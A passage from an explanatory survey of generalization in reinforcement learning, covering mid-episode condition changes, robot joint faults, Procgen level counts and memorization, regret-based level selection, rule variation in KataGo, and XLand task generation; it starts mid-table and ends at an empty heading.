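| Swinging up a pendulum | -115,649 | -80,745 | -108,771 | -78,892 |
| Driving up a hill | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Walking on four legs | 57,552 | -20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

Training the policy and the estimator together beat training the estimator first on every task, although the difference on the pole task was negligible. Exact knowledge of the variant helped greatly on the hill task but hurt performance on the walking task. Ndir and colleagues had expected exact knowledge to set an upper limit on performance, so the walking result suggests that learning to use the information can be difficult. These results measure learning on the training variants, not zero-shot performance.

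### Training with changes inside the episode

If the variant is fixed for every training episode, a policy can learn to identify it from early evidence and ignore later evidence. In the floor example, training would not penalize a robot that checks only its first step. If the firm floor then turned to ice at step 11, that robot would keep moving fast and finish with 4 + 90 − 200 = −106. A robot that kept checking would take one fast step on the ice, slow down, and finish with 4 + 90 − 20 + 36 = 110.

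The cube policy recovered when the physics changed mid-trial, so training with a fixed variant in each episode doesn't always produce a policy that stops checking which variant it is in. But such training gives the policy no practice with changes and no information about how often they happen.

The best behavior depends on how often the floor changes. Suppose the floor changes type with probability q before each step, and the robot always knows which floor it was on at the previous step. After a step on firm floor, another fast step earns 10 − 30q on average, the same formula as for the memoryless robot, so the robot should go fast only if q is below 0.2. A policy can learn this only if the floor changes during training, and what it learns will suit actual use only if the floor changes about as often there.

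Noisy evidence makes the difference larger. Suppose the robot's estimate of whether it slipped is right 90 percent of the time, and it has had ten firm readings in a row. If it assumes that the floor never changes, each reading shifts the odds by a factor of 9, so it needs ten icy readings in a row to bring the odds back to even. If it assumes a 5 percent chance of a change at every step, the probability of ice rises to about 35 percent after one icy reading and about 84 percent after two.

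*An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that assumes conditions stay constant for a random time, then jump to new ones without warning. At each step, the method considers every time the last jump could have happened. For each, it estimates the variant using only the observations since then and checks how well that estimate predicted the newest observation. If the estimates from long histories predict badly, a recent jump becomes the most likely explanation, and the method discards the older observations.

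Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared their method with an estimator that assumes one variant per episode, an estimator that assumes each step's variant depends only on the previous step's, and an ordinary recurrent policy. On simulated robots, the recurrent policy did fairly well when a single step was enough to reveal the new conditions, but their method did clearly better when the evidence had to build up over several steps. In a test where an agent chose how fast to send video and audio over a changing network connection, their method performed nearly as well as a policy that received the hidden conditions directly.

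In the robot tests, however, the target direction, speed or location changed, but the physics did not. The method infers such changes partly from the reward, so it must keep receiving the reward during use. This is realistic for some tasks, but a real robot often receives no reward signal.

Several robotics projects change physical conditions within training episodes without explicitly modeling the jumps. Kumar and colleagues redraw the simulated robot's conditions at random moments, with a probability of 0.004 in training and 0.01 in testing. If that probability applies to each of the robot's 100 control steps per second, conditions changed on average every 2.5 seconds in training and every second in testing. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) redraws them every 8 seconds in episodes of up to 83 seconds, or about ten times in a full episode. Fixed intervals are simpler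 to set up than random ones, but a policy with a long enough memory could learn the schedule.

Faults are a clearer case, because a robot usually starts out intact. In *Saving the Limping* (2022), one of the 12 joints of a simulated four-legged robot locks at a random time in the episode. Training includes the moment of failure because the robot's position and surroundings at that moment can greatly affect what happens next. A robot whose joint locks while that leg is in the air has to recover from a different position than one whose leg is carrying weight. An episode that starts with the joint already locked would leave out the transition from working to locked, and the cube policy had never practiced a transition.

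*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) weakens a joint instead of locking it. From a random moment until the episode ends, the simulator multiplies the turning force of one randomly chosen joint by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor starts above 0, so the policy trains on partial failures first. If the robot follows its commanded speed well enough and doesn't fall, the simulator lowers that joint's factor in the next episode, until it reaches 0 and the motor gives no force.

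This puts both the fault and its sudden onset inside the trained range. But each episode has only one faulty joint, which never recovers, so the policy gets no practice with a second failure or a motor that starts working again.

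## How many generated levels an agent needs

In procedural generation, a random seed produces a sequence of numbers that determines a level's length, the positions of its platforms and enemies, and its artwork. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can specify a set of training levels by listing seeds. A 32-bit seed allows about four billion levels.

The standard experiment measures how many of these levels an agent needs.

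1. Researchers fix a number of training levels, such as 200.
2. At the start of each episode, a program picks one of them at random.
3. After a fixed number of training steps, the agent takes a zero-shot test on new levels from the same generator.
4. The researchers repeat the experiment with more or fewer training levels and compare the results.

With 200 training levels, the trained range is exactly those 200 levels. The test shows whether the agent has learned to play the game or only those levels.

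### CoinRun

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment on CoinRun, a game they designed for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only collecting the coin gives a reward.

Agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the experiment was repeated five times with fresh sets. It also compared a small three-layer network with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed.

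| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the agents completed almost all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. For the IMPALA network, the gap between success rates on training levels and new levels fell below 2 percentage points at 4,000 training levels and almost disappeared at 16,000. The smaller network still had a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000, so the number of levels an agent needs depends partly on its network.

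The agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million different ones, one per episode. If the other agents' episodes were about as long, an agent with 100 training levels played each level roughly 20,000 times.

The number also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 cells around it, so it needs memory to search efficiently. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes completed 99.2 percent of those mazes and 87.5 percent of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

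In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with many coins, the agent's score on the training levels fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the set grew from 100 to 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. By contrast, image classifiers usually do worse on their training data as the data set grows. Cobbe and colleagues think the generated levels act as a curriculum, because a large set includes easy levels that teach skills the agent needs for hard ones.

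They also tried to shrink the gap without adding levels, using 500 CoinRun levels. Covering random parts of the image with colored rectangles and penalizing large network weights both helped, but making the agent's actions more random helped more than either. They did this by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one, or by rewarding the agent during training for keeping its choices varied.

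### The Procgen benchmark

CoinRun became the first of 16 generated games in Procgen, a common test that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The games include mazes, shooting games and one in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. All of them use the same image size and the same 15 possible actions, so one training program can run on every game.

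The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order. The agent started every episode on the first level and moved on each time it succeeded. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests with shuffled levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

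Repeating the experiment with many training set sizes takes a lot of compute, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended two protocols. In hard mode, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor for each game. In easy mode, they train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours. Both protocols test agents on the generator's full distribution of levels.

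Procgen's standard setup uses 500 training levels because agents begin to generalize at around that number. Agents tested in this setup have therefore seen far fewer levels than they would need to close the generalization gap.

To compare games, researchers convert the average return R into a normalized score,

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_max is roughly the best achievable return and R_min is the return of a policy trained without seeing the screen. In easy CoinRun, R_min is 5 out of 10, so an agent that can't see anything still collects about half of the coins.

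### Procgen results since 2020

A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference limited agents to 8 million training steps in each of 20 games, four of which the entrants had never seen. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winning team scored 0.61 after training on 200 levels per game, compared with 0.20 for the organizers' baseline. The same team won the track with unlimited training levels, scoring 0.77, so even the best entrants did clearly worse with only 200 levels.

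Later improvements came partly from better networks. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) used the standard easy protocol and gave the agent the last 16 frames instead of one, changed how the network processes them, and doubled the number of filters in each layer. The average score on new levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64. They did not test the frames and the filters separately. Frame stacking and the new processing did not give PPO the same benefit.

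Low image resolution also lowers scores in Procgen, whose 64 × 64 pixel images make small objects hard to recognize. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, rendered the same games at up to 112 × 112 pixels. With each network at its best settings, a modified network that could use the extra detail scored 28 percent higher than IMPALA. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, where more levels alone might not have helped as much.

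The easy protocol has changed little. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) both used 200 training levels. Hard mode is less consistent. Trumpp and colleagues train on 500 levels for 100 million steps instead of 200 million, while *Impoola* (2025) describes hard mode as 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, so hard-mode scores from different papers are not always comparable.

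A gap is also hard to interpret without a comparison with random play. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) makes this comparison for eight games in easy mode. In Heist, the player collects keys, opens locks and steals a gem from a maze, and each completed level gives a return of 10. After 25 million steps of training on 200 levels, the agents averaged 6.94 on those levels and 3.00 on new ones, where random play scored 3.15. Training therefore gave no measurable benefit on new levels.

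Keshari had limited computing power, and his agents scored lower than standard ones in several games. But he notes that in the original benchmark's results, Heist scores on new levels end near 2, which is also close to random play.

### Memorizing the training levels

An agent with few training levels can do well by memorizing them, even though the rules never change. If the floor robot trains in 200 corridors, each with different wallpaper and patches of ice in fixed places, it can learn to recognize each corridor by its wallpaper and move fast everywhere except on the patches it remembers. It would get more reward than a robot that checks for ice, but what it memorized would not help it in a new corridor.

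Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent that memorizes its training levels to a speed-runner, who knows a game level by heart and finishes it as fast as possible. A generated level always responds in the same way to the same sequence of actions, so if the agent can tell which level it is in, its best policy is to repeat the best sequence for that level. It may recognize the level from the background or from early events, such as two enemies before the first platform.

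Hiding the background doesn't solve the problem. A policy with memory needs the episode's history to infer what the current image doesn't show, and that history can also identify the level.

Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy that ignores which level it is in can do worse on the training levels than one that uses this information. Training to maximize return on those levels therefore favors memorizing them. They also derive an upper limit on the expected gap between return on the training levels and return on new ones. The limit grows with how much information the policy contains about its particular training levels and shrinks with the square root of their number. Using four times as many levels would halve the limit if the amount of information stayed the same.

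In a CoinRun test with 500 training levels and a reward of 10 for the coin, the baseline agent averaged 9.74 on the training levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on those same training levels and 9.05 on new ones. On training levels that the agents completed, the baseline finished about 5 steps sooner on average, in episodes of 45 to 50 steps. On new levels it finished only 1.5 steps sooner. Both differences varied widely between levels.

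Bertran and colleagues discouraged memorizing by dividing the training levels into groups and training a separate policy for each, with most of the network shared. During training, the agent acted on the average of these policies, so a shortcut that worked in only one group had little influence. This raised the score on new levels from 7.47 to 8.23, still well below the 9.05 reached by training on unlimited levels.

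### Uncertainty about a new level

Besides memorization, uncertainty can also cause a gap between training and test performance. An agent that has seen few levels can't be sure what a new one requires, and a policy that is best on every training level may handle this uncertainty badly.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every training map perfectly, so training favors the map. But if it reads only 80 percent of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

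The map contains everything the robot needs, so a perfect map reader would need no memory. But the robot has seen too few maps to read new ones reliably.

1. Many possible versions of the full game agree with everything that happened in the training levels but differ in the levels the agent hasn't seen. In the zoo example, each version is a different way of reading maps that fits all the training maps.
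2. Given the training data D, each possible version M has some probability, P(M | D).
3. In a test episode, one version is true. It stays the same throughout the episode, and the agent doesn't know which one it is.
4. The expected test return of a policy π is therefore its average return over the possible versions,

   J(π) = E_M∼P(M|D) [ J_M(π) ],

   where J_M(π) is its expected return if M is true.

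The formula assumes that the probabilities were reasonable before training began. It has the same form as the objective for a robot that can't sense which floor it is on, except that here the agent doesn't know the variant because its experience is limited. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*. "Epistemic" refers to knowledge, and a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything relevant.

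The best policy therefore generally needs memory, as it does on a hidden floor, and it may take actions that would be wrong in every version if the agent knew which one was true. Looking through windows is one example, since an agent that knew the version would always do better by reading the map correctly.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent lost 1 point for each wrong guess and saw the same picture until it guessed correctly. With a standard algorithm, it learned to keep giving the same answer for a given picture. This worked perfectly on the training pictures, but if its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely.

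Suppose an agent has 20 guesses to label a new picture and loses one point for each wrong guess. It assigns probability 0.7 to a shirt, 0.2 to a coat and 0.1 to a dress. If it always answers "shirt", it loses 20 points in 30 percent of cases, or 6 on average. If it remembers its guesses and tries the next most likely answer each time, it loses 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 on average.

Without memory, the agent does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and it loses about 1.6 points on average. This helps explain why random actions improved test scores in CoinRun, since an agent that sometimes acts at random can escape from a mistake.

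Keshari's results in Miner, a digging game, fit the same explanation. The same networks averaged 5.93 on new levels when they drew actions from their learned probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play averaged 1.17. Keshari suggests that the agents may have repeated a failing route in the second case, but he did not test this.

The size of the gap therefore depends on how agents choose actions during testing. In Keshari's review of 12 published Procgen programs, nine drew test actions at random without explicitly setting a rule in the test code. In Miner, the gap was 1.55 with random draws and 0.61 when the agents always took their most probable action, but the agents with the smaller gap performed worse than random.

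Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness to an agent's actions in every situation can produce a policy far from the best one, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is at that point. An agent should act decisively in a maze like those it has trained on and explore more in an unfamiliar one.

LEEP trains four policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels. Where the policies disagree, the agent is probably uncertain. To combine them, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. An action therefore stays available if even one policy favors it. A penalty during training keeps the four policies from differing too much.

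With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. When Ghosh and colleagues reduced the Maze game to 50 training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. LEEP uses only four policies to represent all possible versions of the game. Ghosh and colleagues call this a crude approximation.

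More training levels reduce the uncertainty because fewer versions of the game remain possible. This is one reason the gap closes as the number of levels grows.

### Choosing which levels to practice on

Drawing levels at random wastes practice on those the agent has already mastered, as with Lunar Lander's strong engines, and on others that are still too hard. Several methods instead select levels with high *regret*,

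regret(π, c) = R*(c) − R(π, c),

which is the formula for the sim-to-real gap with a game level c in place of the real environment. An easy level has low regret once the agent has mastered it. An impossible level also has no regret, because even the best policy fails. This avoids the trap of worst-case training, which can concentrate on variants that nobody can solve.

Since nobody knows R*(c) for a new level, the methods have to estimate the regret. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses three learning agents. One builds levels, for example by placing walls in a maze. The other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, both try to solve each level. The estimate is

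regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

The level builder's reward is this estimate, while the two players learn from their own returns. If the antagonist earns 0.8 in a maze and the protagonist averages 0.3, the builder receives 0.5. If the maze has no exit, both players earn 0 and so does the builder. The builder therefore gains most from levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. On complex mazes designed by people, protagonists trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained on random mazes.

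However, PAIRED has to train three agents whose behavior keeps changing, which makes learning unstable. The estimate is also only as good as the antagonist. If both players fail on a hard but solvable level, the level looks impossible and the builder gets no reward for generating it.

*Prioritized Level Replay*, by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), needs no level builder. It works with any generator.

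1. The program sometimes draws a new level from the generator and sometimes replays one the agent has already met.
2. After each episode, it scores the level by how far the agent's returns differed from what its network had predicted. A large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn there.
3. When it replays a level, it favors high scores. It also gives some weight to levels that it hasn't played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

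On Procgen, this method matched the best previous results on new levels. Combined with an earlier method that alters the images during training, it improved test returns by more than 76 percent over standard training. With a fixed set of 200 levels, the method only changes how often the agent plays each one, so it can't add the variety that thousands more levels would.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds small edits to replay. The program takes a level with a high score, changes a few details such as the position of a wall, and keeps the result if it also gets a high score. Levels start simple and become more complicated as the agent improves. Agents trained with ACCEL were more likely than agents trained with the earlier methods to solve mazes much larger than the training mazes. But a designer has to define the possible edits, so they can't add a kind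 of obstacle that the designer left out.

The main weakness of these methods is their estimate of regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found in *No Regrets* (2024) that the scores used in practice tracked how often the agent succeeded, not its true regret. Much of the training therefore went to levels the agent had already mastered. They got better results in several tasks by choosing levels that the agent solved only some of the time.

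### New levels from the same generator

An agent with no generalization gap plays new levels as well as its training levels, but the same program made both, so both can share the same patterns. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that runs right and avoids obstacles could close the gap as completely as one that looks for the coin, and the difference would show only on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

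In 2018, before CoinRun, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues studied changes in the level generator using four games based on classic video games. Cobbe and colleagues report that agents regularly overfitted to their training distribution when the difficulty changed between training and testing. Their performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels. Training on more levels from one generator doesn't necessarily prepare an agent for levels from another.

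The levels of a game also share the same rules. In every Heist level, a key opens the lock of its own color. Only the layout changes, so an agent could train on millions of these levels without ever needing to check whether a key still works. But a program can generate rules as well as layouts, and researchers can then vary the number of rule sets in training as they vary the number of levels.

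## Training over different sets of rules

Rules are harder to vary than friction or level layout because they rarely form a smooth range that a program can sample. An agent also has to know or find out which rules apply, since a wrong guess can make a good policy useless.

### How a rule differs from a physical quantity

A walking policy that works well at a friction of 0.50 will usually work almost as well at 0.51. But many rules have no intermediate values. For example, a key either opens a lock or doesn't.

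Rule sets that look nearly identical can also require opposite behavior. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) builds the goals of its games from conditions such as seeing an opponent or holding a ball, and any condition can be negated. Suppose one game gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent sees its opponent, and another gives a reward of 1 for every step in which it doesn't. A policy that behaves the same way in both games and sees the opponent in a share x of the steps averages a reward of x per step in the first game and 1 − x in the second. Its average across the two games is one half whatever x is, so no such policy does better than any other.

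Go has subtler examples. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. White moves second and gets bonus points, called *komi*, as compensation. Under area scoring, players count their stones and the empty points they surround. Under Japanese scoring, they count surrounded points and captured stones. On a 7 × 7 board, the fair komi appears to be 9 points under area scoring and 8 under Japanese scoring, according to KataGo's opening books. With a komi of 8.5, perfect play would therefore win for Black under area scoring and for White under Japanese scoring. KataGo's 7 × 7 notes also describe a sequence of moves for White that is clearly better than the older sequences only under Japanese scoring.

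Rules also combine, so ten rules that can each be on or off make 1,024 rule sets. KataGo's 2021 rules page lists three alternative rules about repeating a position, two about capturing one's own stones, and two scoring systems, one of which has an optional bonus called the button. These choices alone give 18 rule sets.

Two rule changes together can produce behavior that neither would cause alone. In KataGo's version of Japanese scoring, players end the game by capturing the stones that human players would simply agree are lost. This clean-up needs a different rule about repetition and a compensation of one point per move so that players don't lose points by capturing. If both changes took effect together, players would in some positions fight over who passes first, which doesn't happen in real Japanese play. KataGo therefore has two clean-up phases, the first with only the new repetition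 rule and the second with both changes. An agent trained on each change separately would have had no reason to learn about the fight over passing.

### Knowing the rules or working them out

Designers can give the policy the current rules as an input, which makes it context-aware, or leave it to infer them from what happens.

Suppose a robot has four objects on a table, which make six possible pairs. Bringing one particular pair together earns a reward. The robot gets six attempts and has time to try one pair in each. A robot that knows the rule succeeds six times. A robot that picks pairs at random and remembers nothing succeeds once on average. A robot that remembers which pairs failed is equally likely to find the right pair on any of the six attempts, and then repeats it, so it succeeds 3.5 times on average.

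Knowing the rule adds 2.5 successes here, but only if the input is correct. If the rule changes after the third attempt and nobody updates the input, the informed robot keeps bringing the wrong pair together, unless it also learned in training that the input can be wrong. A robot that infers the rule can detect that its pair no longer works if its training included such changes. Otherwise it may have learned to stop checking, as a policy can when the floor never changes within a training episode.

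### Agents trained under a single set of rules

Training over rule variants has to work better than training under one set of rules and hoping the skills carry over. Atari games are convenient for testing whether they do, because many of the original cartridges had several game modes and difficulty settings. In 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a game's default mode and ran them in other modes without further training. The modes had the same controls and similar graphics but differed in ways such as having denser traffic on a road the player has to cross.

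The agents generally did poorly in modes they had not trained in. Penalizing large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training are two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They made the learned skills more reusable and the network a better starting point for further training in the new mode, though neither method gave the agents practice with a second set of rules.

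In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on Atari games modified to be easier, so that lower scores could not be explained by added difficulty. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which should make it easier to score. People coped well with the simplified games, but the agents' scores dropped sharply across several learning algorithms and network designs. A plausible explanation for Pong is that the opponent normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to track the opponent instead of the ball. That strategy works throughout training but fails when the opponent stops moving.

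These experiments show that training under one set of rules prepares an agent poorly for others, even easier ones. They don't show that training under varied rules would work better. To find out, researchers would have to train two otherwise similar agents, one under varied rules and one under a single set, and test both on the same changes.

### KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that receives the rules as input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it learned by playing against itself, starting from random play. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead. The search results become training data for the network.

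KataGo's network receives information about the rules in two forms. For each point on the board, it gets 18 yes-or-no facts, one of which marks moves that are illegal because they would repeat a position. It also gets ten numbers about the game as a whole, including the komi divided by 15, two numbers that identify the repetition rule, and one that shows whether players may capture their own stones. The search also follows the actual rules when it plays moves ahead, so KataGo won't choose an illegal move even if the network misjudges it.

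Before each training game, a program draws a variant.

1. It chooses with equal probability between two versions of *superko*, a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. One version compares only the stones, and the other also considers whose turn it is. The program makes a second even choice about whether players may capture their own stones.
2. It draws a board size. At first, 37.5 percent of games used the full 19 × 19 board, and after two days of training 50 percent did. The rest used boards from 9 × 9 to 18 × 18, with larger boards more common.
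3. It draws the komi from a bell curve centered on 7 with a standard deviation of 1, rounded to a whole or half number. In 5 percent of games the standard deviation is 10, which gives the network some experience with extreme values.

The main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Only about 1 percent of these, or roughly 40,000, used the smallest board.

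Wu writes that the randomization produces a single model that works across all of these variations. His strength tests do not measure this, because they all used a 19 × 19 board, a komi of 7.5 and one set of rules. In the main comparison, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF, a strong program that Facebook had trained with about 50 times as much computing power. Wu also removed several of KataGo's features one at a time to measure their effect, but he did not test the randomized rules this way. He thought the variation had little effect on strength. Its main purpose was to make KataGo more useful for people analyzing their own games, which may have unusual rules or mistakes that strong players don't make.

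A later run, dated December 2019 to June 2020 in KataGo's training history, added Japanese rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that training by then varied the scoring system, the repetition rule, whether players could capture their own stones, and the use of the button and of a tax on groups of stones. The network received all of these settings as input.

KataGo's play under the group tax is the clearest sign that it uses this information. Under this ancient rule, a player loses two points for each surviving group of stones, and so wants fewer, larger groups. In the sample games that Wu posted online as lightvector in *Some more group tax games! ("ancient" rules)*, KataGo claimed less territory early on, played more toward the center and avoided some of the corner invasions that Go programs are known for. Its style changes in a sensible direction, but the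 games don't show how close it comes to a program trained only under the tax.

#### Rare positions and outdated rules

Training on a rule does not guarantee that the network will handle every position where the rule matters. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained a second program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. One such attacker won 91 percent of games against a KataGo that examined 512 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. Training the attacker took 6 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

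The attack leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, after which it needs to capture one back. Superko forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids. However, giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without superko, so the mistake is not simply a failure to apply the rule. Such positions were presumably rare in KataGo's games against itself, and sampling the rule for every game doesn't ensure that positions where it matters come up often enough.

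A small correction to the rules can also make a network outdated. In early 2021, KataGo's developers changed their Japanese rules because the old version treated one kind of repeated capture differently from real Japanese play. According to KataGo's rules page, networks trained before the change may misjudge these positions even in the updated program. Other changes may need no new training. On the same page, the developers suggest that if the program banned one common type of repetition outright, a network trained without the ban should still work for all practical purposes. This is an expectation, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the search would exclude the banned moves for the network.

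#### Board size

Board size behaves more like a physical quantity than like a rule. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning it applies the same local calculations everywhere on the board, and *Large board go (21x21 and up)* explains that most of the network's layers work the same way on a board of any size. The official networks trained on boards of up to 19 × 19, but according to KataGo's release notes, most of them probably still play well on somewhat larger boards, and better on 21 × 21 than on 29 × 29.

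*Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, a forum discussion, compares an official KataGo network with one given additional training on large boards. The network with additional training was about 200 Elo points stronger at 25 × 25, a lead that means winning about three games in four. At 29 × 29 it was about 600 points stronger and won 395 of 400 games. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the official networks start to behave nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide. A designer can anticipate this decline because it is gradual, but a network cannot be slightly outside its training range on a rule that is either on or off.

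The same page describes a network that trained only on 9 × 9 boards for several months. It is probably still among the strongest KataGo networks at that size, even compared with newer ones, but it can no longer evaluate other sizes accurately. Training on many variants therefore makes KataGo somewhat weaker at individual ones, and it keeps its breadth only as long as training includes all of them.

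### XLand in 2021

KataGo's variants are all versions of one game, whereas Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind generated different games for XLand. In each game, up to three players move through a 3D space containing ramps, walls and movable objects in three colors and four shapes. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

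A task has three parts. The first is the world, meaning the terrain and the starting positions of players and objects. The second is the game, which gives each player a goal. The third is the behavior of the other players. Goals are combinations of simple conditions, such as being near an object, standing on a floor of a certain color, or holding something. A player could have the goal of holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else of being near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. In symbols, the reward at each step is

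r = max over options i of (min over conditions j of φᵢⱼ),

where φᵢⱼ is 1 if condition j of option i is true and 0 if it isn't. The minimum is 1 only if every condition of an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Changing a single condition creates a new game, so the designers can move gradually from one game to another even though each condition is either true or false.

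Each agent in XLand receives its own goal as an input. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from its camera image whether its goal is satisfied. The goal, and so the rule for success, varies between tasks, but the rules for how objects behave, including gadgets, movement and physics, stay the same.

Drawing tasks evenly from this space did not work well. Stooke and colleagues adjusted the mixture of tasks as the agents improved and trained several generations of agents, with new agents first learning from earlier ones. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 different games and scored some reward on every test task that a person could solve. These tasks included hand-made versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, though the agent had never trained on a capture-the-flag game.

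This result doesn't show that the agent played the new games well. An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns 1 for each step in which its goal is satisfied, so a single successful step counts as scoring some reward. Stooke and colleagues describe behavior that looks like general-purpose trial and error, such as moving objects around until a rewarding arrangement appears. This strategy can earn some reward in many games without being good at any of them. They also found that 100 million steps of additional training on a new task, about 30 minutes of computing in their setup, could raise the agent's score drastically. The agent therefore still had much to learn about the new games after its varied training.

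Capture the flag was new to the agent, but the game's goal, to bring two cubes to one's own floor, combines the same kinds of objects and conditions as the training goals.

### Hidden rules in XLand 2.0

DeepMind's next version also changes what objects do. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), its Adaptive Agents Team added *production rules*, each with a condition and a result. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube takes their place. A game can have several of these rules, and the team estimates more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

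The designers can hide a production rule completely, so that the agent knows only that a rule exists. They can also hide which object a rule involves or what relation the objects must be in, such as being near each other. The agent then has to experiment. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear until the next attempt.

An attempt, or *trial*, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, the agent gets one to six trials before its memory is wiped and a new task begins. Unlike the 2021 agent, it receives its previous reward, which shows it whether an experiment worked.

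An ordinary recurrent network, whose memory is a single running summary, did not learn to adapt in this environment. The agents that did adapt could store individual past moments and look back at the relevant ones. The main design was a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with up to about 500 million parameters.

The team filtered out tasks that were too hard or too easy, partly by comparing the agent's score with that of a policy that does nothing. They replayed tasks with high estimated regret, as the methods for choosing game levels do. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives the general reason for such selection, which is that useful tasks become less likely to come up by chance as the number of possible combinations grows.

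On held-out tasks, the agent first experimented, found a solution within a few trials and then improved it. The team reports that on hand-made tasks it adapted about as quickly as human players who had practiced in the environment. Performance improved with larger networks, longer memories and a richer set of training tasks. The improvement from richer tasks is direct evidence that variety helps, because it comes from comparing agents trained on different task distributions.

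The test has limits. Held-out tasks have new rules, but the rules always consist of a condition and a list of objects to create, the form the agent has practiced with. The rules also stay the same throughout an episode, and the agent's memory starts empty whenever they change, so it never has to notice that a rule it has worked out is no longer true. The world returns to almost exactly the same state at the start of each trial, so a mistake can spoil at most one trial, whereas damage a robot does in a real building lasts.

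### XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix

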